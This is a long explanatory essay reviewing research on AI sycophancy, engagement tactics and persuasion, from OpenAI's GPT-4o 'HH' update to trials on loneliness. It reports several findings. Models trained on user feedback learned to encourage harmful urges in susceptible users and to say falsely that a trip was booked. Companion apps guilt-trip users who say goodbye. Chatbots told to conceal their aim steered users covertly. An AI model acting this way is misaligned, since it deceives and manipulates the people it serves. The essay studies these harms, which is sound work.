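OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* article, the company showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own questions and trained updates to the model on their choices. People involved in the training said OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. Another *Journal* article, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If so, the training made GPT-4o more appealing without making it much more capable. But users were choosing the answer they preferred at that moment, so OpenAI could have been training the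 model to win approval, with higher engagement as a side effect.

For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the model, kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user, but OpenAI released it anyway.

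OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to changes in training, including a reward based on users' ratings. It says ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it doesn't say how much return visits counted in the trial.

The two accounts are compatible, because the ratings affected what the model learned and the trial affected which finished version OpenAI chose. Choosing once among a handful of candidates has much less influence than training on millions of examples, and it can't produce a trait that none of the candidates has. Most likely, training made HH sycophantic and the trial results then counted in its favour.

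OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH had also done well on daily return visits, so a measure based on those might have favoured it again.

To withdraw HH, OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then returned users to the previous version, from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people were therefore still using a sycophantic model after the withdrawal, though a milder one than HH.

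In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Users objected so strongly that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though developers could still build on it. The company said that it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure was low partly because OpenAI had restricted access to the model. Only paying users could select it, and they had to do so from a submenu each time they started a chat. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that OpenAI had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Because so few people still used GPT-4o, removing it probably reduced engagement only slightly, so the decision is little evidence of how OpenAI would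 weigh safety against a large loss of users.

### Training on simulated users

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran similar training on a small scale in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, whose replies and ratings came from other language models. They then trained it to give more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, and repeated the process with the updated model. Their method needs only ratings of single replies, which chatbot users normally give, rather than choices between two replies.

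The researchers simulated four situations. In the first, a user told a chatbot therapist about a strong urge, such as to take drugs or steal, and approved of replies that supported it. In the second, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and then rate the chatbot higher. In the third, a user asked political questions and liked answers that agreed with them. In the fourth, a user wanted to book a trip, but the chatbot's booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error.

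Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. The booking chatbot learned to say falsely that it had booked the trip.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy situation more realistic by having only some users reward them. The background notes for these users hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the notes for the others hinted that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the rest sound advice. The result held even when the notes didn't describe susceptible users as gullible.

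A calculation with invented numbers shows why training can find such a small group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. They approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 20% of the time. The other 980 approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Approvals from 20 susceptible users | Approvals from 980 others | Total |
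|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Encourages everyone | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 18 | 784 | 802 |

The model gets the most approval by treating the groups differently, so training reinforces this whenever the model can tell them apart. Yet total approval rises by less than 2%, so a company that looked only at the average could easily miss the change. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal it either, since the trained model in the 2% case scored no worse than the original.

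This kind of targeting is much harder to learn from paid raters than from users. A user's messages contain clues about the person who will rate the reply, but a model usually has no information about the particular paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. The researchers then had another model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying. But the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

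The experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and used simulated users, some of whose reactions they acknowledge were unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but that doesn't establish how the far more capable models of 2025 and 2026 would respond. The training rewarded approval rather than time spent, and the therapist gave only one reply, so it was not rewarded for prolonging the chat. The experiments are therefore better evidence about sycophancy than about keeping people talking.

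### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which shows researchers explicitly that they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. Farewells were more common in long conversations.

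De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges of small talk, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's next reply. They sorted the replies by hand, counting a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

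PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers support for well-being, gave no manipulative replies to its 200 farewells. The paper's abstract applies the 37% figure to all 1,200 farewells, but the rate is about 31% when Flourish is included. The abstract also calls the farewells "real", although simulated users sent them to real apps.

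De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as a sign that a company's purpose affects how its app behaves. But Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in more than its purpose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye because that is his role. The researchers don't know whether the replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

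To measure the effect on people, the researchers recruited 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. They told each participant to say goodbye, and the chatbot responded with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a slightly different neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

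| Reply to the goodbye | Time before leaving | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm in the story | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

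All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline claim of a fourteenfold effect refers to the number of messages people sent after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. That hint added about 80 seconds. Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Some were polite even when the chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening.

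Participants' ratings of their feelings suggest they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. But they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, which may have made it easier to linger than if they'd had their own reason to leave, such as wanting to sleep. The study also followed each person for only a few minutes, so it can't show whether such replies increase use over months.

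The results don't fit the idea that companies have tuned these replies for profit. Replies hinting that the chatbot had something more to say kept people longest without making them more eager to quit, so a company trying to maximise retention should favour them. But in the audit, they made up only about 16% of manipulative replies. The most common type, at 34%, made users feel they were leaving too soon. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used it, although its researchers had openly trained a system to prolong conversations two years earlier. Its system may have changed since, but training for engagement evidently doesn't have to produce manipulative replies when users say goodbye.

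The hint was also the same for everyone and did not refer to anything the participant had said. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. A video that promises a surprise at the end relies on the same curiosity. The goodbye experiments therefore provide little evidence that chatbots keep people talking mainly by adapting to them.

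### General assistants

De Freitas and colleagues left out general assistants such as ChatGPT because, unlike companion apps, they mostly don't sell an emotional relationship, so the study's percentages don't measure how ChatGPT responds when someone says goodnight.

The staff members' complaint about HH is one piece of evidence that a general assistant can press people to keep talking. More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which report that the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The second phrase resembles the hint that kept people longest in the goodbye experiment, but the first can introduce a useful offer, such as turning a recipe into a shopping list. OpenAI doesn't explain how common these phrases were, why the model used them, or how far the update reduced them.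 The phrases also come at the end of ordinary answers, whereas the companion apps were responding to people who had said they were leaving.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraging language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the chatbot. This is evidence of what the company intends, but only tests like those on the companion apps could show whether its models behave that way.

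### Habit or goal

A recorded message that asks callers to stay on the line may keep some of them there, but it plays the same way regardless of what they do. The car salesperson in Rosenberg's comparison changes tactics when one fails, while still pursuing the same goal. One can check for this behavior in a chatbot without deciding whether it has intentions in any deeper sense.

A developer can train a chatbot to stop asking whether the user is leaving already. That is enough if the question is merely a habit, but if the chatbot's replies are directed at keeping the user there, it may still do so in other ways.

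Suppose the man who quarrelled with his brother says he is going to bed. The chatbot asks how long they have been at odds. He ignores the question and says goodnight again. A chatbot with a fixed habit would let him go or ask another question like it. One that passed the test might offer to draft a message to the brother and, if the man declined, say it had noticed something important about the quarrel.

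The audit of companion apps couldn't detect this, because it recorded only one goodbye and one reply. The experiments came slightly closer, since some participants kept trying to leave. One of them received two more pleas, the first asking whether the chatbot mattered to them at all and the second saying that it feared being left alone. The chatbot persisted, but it used the same tactic. The researchers had also written a manipulative line into the conversation beforehand, and the chatbot may simply have continued in that style.

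In the training experiments by Williams and colleagues, the booking assistant began to talk users out of booking when the filter removed conversations with lies. Both tactics won approval. But the change took place over rounds of training, which weakened one tactic and strengthened the other, so it doesn't show that a finished model would switch tactics when a user resisted. Conversations in this situation had only two turns, which left little room for such a switch. The model did behave differently with susceptible users, but a fixed rule for each kind of user would produce the same differences.

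The trained model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. When the researchers let the therapist model write private notes before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. The researchers warn that such notes may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

In a better experiment, simulated users would say goodbye several times and reject whatever the chatbot tried. Varied replies alone wouldn't show that the chatbot was trying to keep them talking, because chatbots rarely repeat themselves word for word. The researchers would also need a comparison group of simulated users who rejected the same offers but didn't want to leave. If the chatbot gave new reasons to continue mainly when users were about to leave, and stopped once they agreed to stay, a fixed habit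 would be a poor explanation.

A feed might also pass a version of this test. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulated recommender that changed what it showed partway through a session to gain more clicks. A chatbot that changed tactics to keep someone talking would be more worrying than one that used clingy language, but this wouldn't in itself distinguish it from a feed.

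## Whether conversation influences people more than ranking or reading

The goodbye experiments measured how long a chatbot could keep people in a conversation. Researchers have mostly studied persuasion to find out whether it can also change what people choose or believe. They give the chatbot a goal, such as selling a book or defending a policy, and measure how far people's choices or views shift in that direction. If replying to someone's own words is especially persuasive, a chatbot should influence people more than a ranked list or a written argument can.

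### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared a chatbot with ranked search. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The software treated a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

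Some participants used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five recent models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. For each search it made, the chatbot showed five books in a row, with the sponsored one first. One version described every book neutrally. Salvi and colleagues instructed another to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. They also tested the persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and separately with an instruction to hide what it was doing.

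| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that only placed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the percentage of books each participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged over all participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and most people noticed none. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

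The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the 5.7-point fall in sponsored choices was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so differences between the two groups of participants could have hidden or exaggerated a small effect. Telling the chatbot to conceal its aim reduced sponsored choices much more, by 20.5 points, apparently because the chatbot then treated the other books more fairly. People still chose sponsored books far more often than with the neutral chatbot.

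People didn't seem to regret these choices. Each participant could keep the book or take a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points among users of a persuasive chatbot and by 3.2 points among users of the neutral one. The fall of 1.2 points among search users was not significant. People may resent being steered by a chatbot more than by a search page. However, the researchers also presented the experiment at that point as a study of manipulation by AI, which may have made chatbot users more suspicious.

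### Format against objective

The persuasive chatbot led 38.8 percentage points more people to a sponsored book than the search page did. The neutral chatbot makes it possible to split that gap in two:

change of interface: 26.8 − 22.4 = 4.4 points

instruction to persuade: 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 points

The 4.4 points could be due to chance, while the instruction accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gap. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the influence comes mainly from the models' persuasiveness, not the conversational format. This counts against the idea that a chat window is dangerous in itself. A chatbot that put sponsored books first but didn't argue for them influenced people little more than a search page did.

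But the split doesn't show how much of the 34.4 points depended on conversation. Salvi and colleagues tested neutral search, neutral chat and persuasive chat. They did not test a search page with persuasive descriptions beside the books, where the reader can't reply.

The published results are equally consistent with two possible outcomes for such a page. If 57% of its users had chosen a sponsored book, persuasive writing would explain nearly the whole gap, and dialogue would add only about four points, as it did with neutral descriptions. If 22% had, the same as with ordinary search, persuasion would work only within a conversation, and the format would matter a great deal.

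Judging by the chatbot's techniques, a static page would probably have kept a good part of the effect. The chatbot wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It was also much more likely to warn people off the other books, describe them flatly, and link the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. These last three techniques were all associated with more sponsored choices, the warnings most strongly. A shop could print warnings and flat descriptions on an ordinary page. Linking a book to someone's tastes is easier in a chat, because the reader has just described them, though a shop could use past purchases. The conclusion about a static page is only an inference, since the models chose these techniques themselves and may have used them more with readers who were already easy to persuade.

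The search page was also a weak stand-in for a ranked feed. It matched books to the words a person typed and then promoted two of them at random, whereas TikTok's software learns from people's reactions. A shop that promoted the sponsored books each reader was most likely to want would presumably have done better than 22.4%. The chatbot might also have done better with sponsored books chosen this way, since its were random too.

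### Conversation against a written argument

Experiments on political opinion come closer to the missing condition, because they compare a persuasive chatbot with a persuasive text. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Some participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. Others read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written.

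A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than a message written by GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about seven points and the conversations by about ten, so a message that takes a minute to read had about two-thirds as much influence as a conversation.

When the researchers followed up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. This shows that conversation can change opinions for at least a month, but it does not show that the effects of conversation last longer than those of reading.

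The extra three points or so could come from the exchange itself or from the amount the chatbot said. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for a chatbot to say far more than fits into 200 words. There is good evidence that the amount matters. Conversations were 27% more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence than when they simply told them to be persuasive. Across eight such instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A longer essay making the same claims as the chatbot might therefore have closed some of the gap.

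*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five arguments and five facts, about either recycling or public transport, as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. People rated the chat most highly, and it increased how important they thought the topic was, so conversation seemed to add something beyond the content. However, these findings rest on people's own ratings, which can mislead. Game players reported learning less than essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz a day later.

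*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over reading a message. In two experiments, each with more than 1,800 Americans, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some people read a generic message, and some read one tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued with them directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" in which it asked questions and drew out their own doubts. Most of these approaches shifted opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, with little difference between them, though the interview was often the least effective.

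Several differences in design may explain why the two groups of researchers disagree. Argyle and colleagues used an older model, told it to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade people, and limited the conversations to a few minutes at most. Their summaries of GPT-4's arguments had much the same core content in every condition, whereas the chatbot in the British experiments was free to keep adding facts. The motivational interview offered no new information, so its poor results fit the idea that information accounts for much of the persuasion.

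The results may also conflict less than they appear to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 points or more, so they would have noticed a three-point gap. But every approach in their experiments had a small effect. If conversation increases a message's effect by 41% to 52%, it would add only one or two points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, which they could have missed.

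A smaller experiment in Hebrew also found no difference. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had people either read AI-written paragraphs on five policy questions or discuss the same questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on Telegram. Readers changed 18.4% of their yes-or-no answers, and people who chatted changed 19.2%. Each group had only 50 people, too few to rule out an advantage for chatting like the one in the British experiments. The researchers also used a second model to shorten the chatbot's messages and match the user's style, which may have removed some of the information that makes chatbots persuasive.

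Of the formats compared with chatbots, video most resembles what appears in a feed. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* describes an experiment in which 5,267 people either used a chatbot, watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement, or received material unrelated to the issue.

The 2025 paper found no evidence that the chatbot, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, persuaded people more than the advertisement did. Newer models might do better, but people would still have to give them several minutes of attention, whereas a feed can show someone a short video they never asked for. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, identifies the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot as a limit on its use in campaigns.

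### What personal data and training add

Interactivity and personalisation are easy to confuse. A conversation is interactive if each message responds to the person's last one. A message is personalised if its writer uses information about the recipient, such as their age, political party or existing opinions. A fundraising letter that mentions the reader's home town is personalised but not interactive. A call to a helpline is interactive, but it isn't personalised at first because the person answering knows nothing about the caller.

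In the British experiments, interactivity added about three points and personal data added 0.43. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the models each person's initial opinion and reasons, training them on conversations that included such details, and using the details to select replies. No method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring a written message, and no clear gain from talking with a chatbot over reading the tailored message. The second comparison isolates the effect of dialogue better than comparing the chatbot with the generic message, because the chatbot and the writer of the tailored message had the same background information.

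Other results on personalisation are mixed. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that targeted messages were not necessarily more effective than good generic ones. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 beat human opponents in debates when it had personal information and only matched them when it didn't, but comparisons with humans don't isolate the effect of the information.

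The figure of 0.43 points is weak support for Rosenberg's forecast that agents will gain great power from detailed profiles. It is much weaker evidence about the power of replying to a person's own doubts, because people in the conversations without personal data could also tell the chatbot what they thought and get an answer. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a profile to a chatbot that already responds. To isolate the effect of responding, researchers could compare an ordinary chatbot with one that sends the same arguments in a fixed order whatever the person says. Without such a test, the hypothesis that conversation tightens the feedback loop remains open.

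Training for persuasion made more difference than personal data, at least for some models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. The software scored at least 12 candidate replies and, like Chai's system, sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for open models that the researchers had trained only for general conversation, but about 0.6 for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

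A company's ordinary training can have a larger effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told two versions of GPT-4o to persuade people, the March 2025 version shifted opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and a larger share of its claims were inaccurate. Judging by its date, the newer version is probably the one OpenAI went back to after withdrawing HH. Both versions used the same chat format, so the format doesn't explain this difference, just as it doesn't explain most of the gap in the bookshop.

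### AI against expert persuaders

If conversation explained most of a chatbot's influence, a skilled human should be about as persuasive in the same chat window. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

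The AI shifted opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the AI still shifted opinion 4.1 points further than they did.

The AI lost that lead and did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held its replies to a similar length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the AI still had about six exchanges with each person, but the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its answers could be just as responsive, so the lost persuasion came from cutting the volume or speed of its writing.

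The difference in length makes the comparison with reading harder to interpret. At 294 words a reply, six or seven replies come to nearly 2,000 words, about ten times the length of the static message in the 2025 experiments. Nobody has shown whether a 2,000-word essay with 37 claims would persuade people as well. Many would stop reading before the end, and one advantage of conversation may be that it gets people to read material they would otherwise skip.

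The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In a separate experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations full of information did less to produce political action, even though such conversations are good at changing opinions.

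When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who responded, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### From persuasion to harm

These experiments show that chatbots can influence people, which is a necessary step in many of the alleged harms, but they did not measure lost sleep, dependence or delusion. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random among books that matched the request, so sponsored books were on average as suitable as the others, and most readers probably lost little by choosing one. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't harm either, and may be an improvement if the arguments are sound.

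The persuasion experiments also tested a different kind of influence from the one in the most serious lawsuits. A persuasive chatbot pushes people towards a position somebody else has chosen, and in Argyle and colleagues' experiments it usually argued against what participants already believed. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with what the user already believes, so experiments on changing people's minds don't show how much more certain the office worker would become when a chatbot confirms his suspicions.

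A chatbot can write persuasively without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday requests for advice and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies, compared with 63% of popular human answers on Reddit. Their broad list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, which good advice often contains. They counted techniques but did not measure anyone's reaction. The bookshop experiment suggests that such techniques matter when they favour one side. When the chatbot wasn't told to sell anything, it described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way, and people chose between them almost as they did on the search page.

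None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a live social feed. A search page, a 200-word message and a single advertisement each lack most of what a feed offers, such as a long record of the user's reactions, many speakers and a visible audience. A fair comparison would give people equal time with each product and let the feed's software learn about its users first.

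## What weeks of use do to the average user

The persuasion experiments measured what a chatbot could do in a few minutes when given a goal. Most people use chatbots and feeds for months without anyone setting such a goal, and a harm may build up too slowly for them to notice. To detect it, researchers randomly assign people to use a product, give it up or use a different version, then compare the groups' averages after days or weeks.

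Random assignment matters because heavy users differ from light users in other ways. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people. They were randomly assigned to use a chatbot by text, in a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. None of this made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. The trial can't show which explanation is right because the amount of use wasn't assigned.

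The chatbot versions in that trial had effects too similar for a trial of its size to tell apart. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so the result doesn't rule out that chatbots affect the average user. Other researchers have varied how readily the chatbot agrees, which might matter more.

### What an agreeable chatbot changes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2026. Half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots did, and half to a version that did not.

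Afterwards, the people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves, on seven-point scales, 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. That chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the difference. People still rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

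The differences were larger in another experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented conflict and a single AI reply, then answered as if they were the person involved. Their ratings differed by 2.07 points for being in the right and 1.34 for willingness to make amends. People may be easier to sway about a conflict that isn't theirs, so the live conversations are a better guide to ordinary use. But those lasted only one sitting, and someone who feels sure they are right after a conversation may still try to make amends the next day.

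In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass through the model removed validating language from its replies.

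Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They did not spend measurably less time with others. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group.

The difference in satisfaction corresponds to a d of 0.20. This measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores spread around the average:

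d = (5.70 − 5.51) / standard deviation = 0.20

The standard deviation must therefore be about 0.95 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the neutral chatbot group would be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Researchers can detect a difference of this size in a trial with hundreds of people in each comparison, but a user or a friend would be unlikely to notice it.

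This result calls for caution. Ibrahim and colleagues planned in advance to measure social satisfaction, but as an exploratory outcome, not one of their four main ones. Of those four, only the preference for AI or human advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The groups were similar in how well they felt others understood them, in intellectual humility and in how favorably they compared themselves with the average person. Their emotional well-being didn't differ either. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the effect might be smaller for someone who mostly asks a chatbot about recipes.

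Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge their relationships against the chatbot. People felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. A friend who interrupts, or asks for the other person's side, may seem less understanding to someone used to a chatbot that does neither. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not assign people to feel more or less understood, so the 41% rests on correlations within the trial.

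The trial also gives some support to the third view of chatbot harm, that agreement can do harm without any attempt to hold people's attention. The researchers varied how much the chatbots agreed with people. The sycophantic and neutral versions both based their replies on what each person had just said, so conversation alone doesn't explain the difference in their effects. Longer use is also an unlikely explanation, because everyone with a chatbot had the same schedule of conversations, each limited to 20 turns. Neither version kept any memory between sessions. The trial gives weaker support to the third view's emphasis on vulnerability. The main effects weren't stronger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI advice, though the researchers didn't test whether they were stronger among people with psychiatric illness.

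People tend to choose the agreeable version when they can. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Using a chatbot or doing without one

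Comparing two chatbots can't show what happens when people start using chatbots. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants, half in each group.

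The people who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Yet they found the conversations pleasant, according to Osmonbekov. Fréget told her that talking to an AI might sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave someone slightly less inclined to call a friend or go out for dinner.

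The direction of these effects is more informative than their statistical significance. With more than 6,000 people in each group, a difference of about 0.035 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the d in Ibrahim's trial, would be statistically significant in a simple comparison. The published summary reports no effect sizes, so the change in loneliness could be very small. The researchers also asked people to talk to an AI every day whether or not they wanted to. Someone who talks to one only after a bad day at work might react differently.

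In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Both groups had agreed to a break, so they differed mainly in its length. After two weeks, the fourteen-day group was less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They had also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

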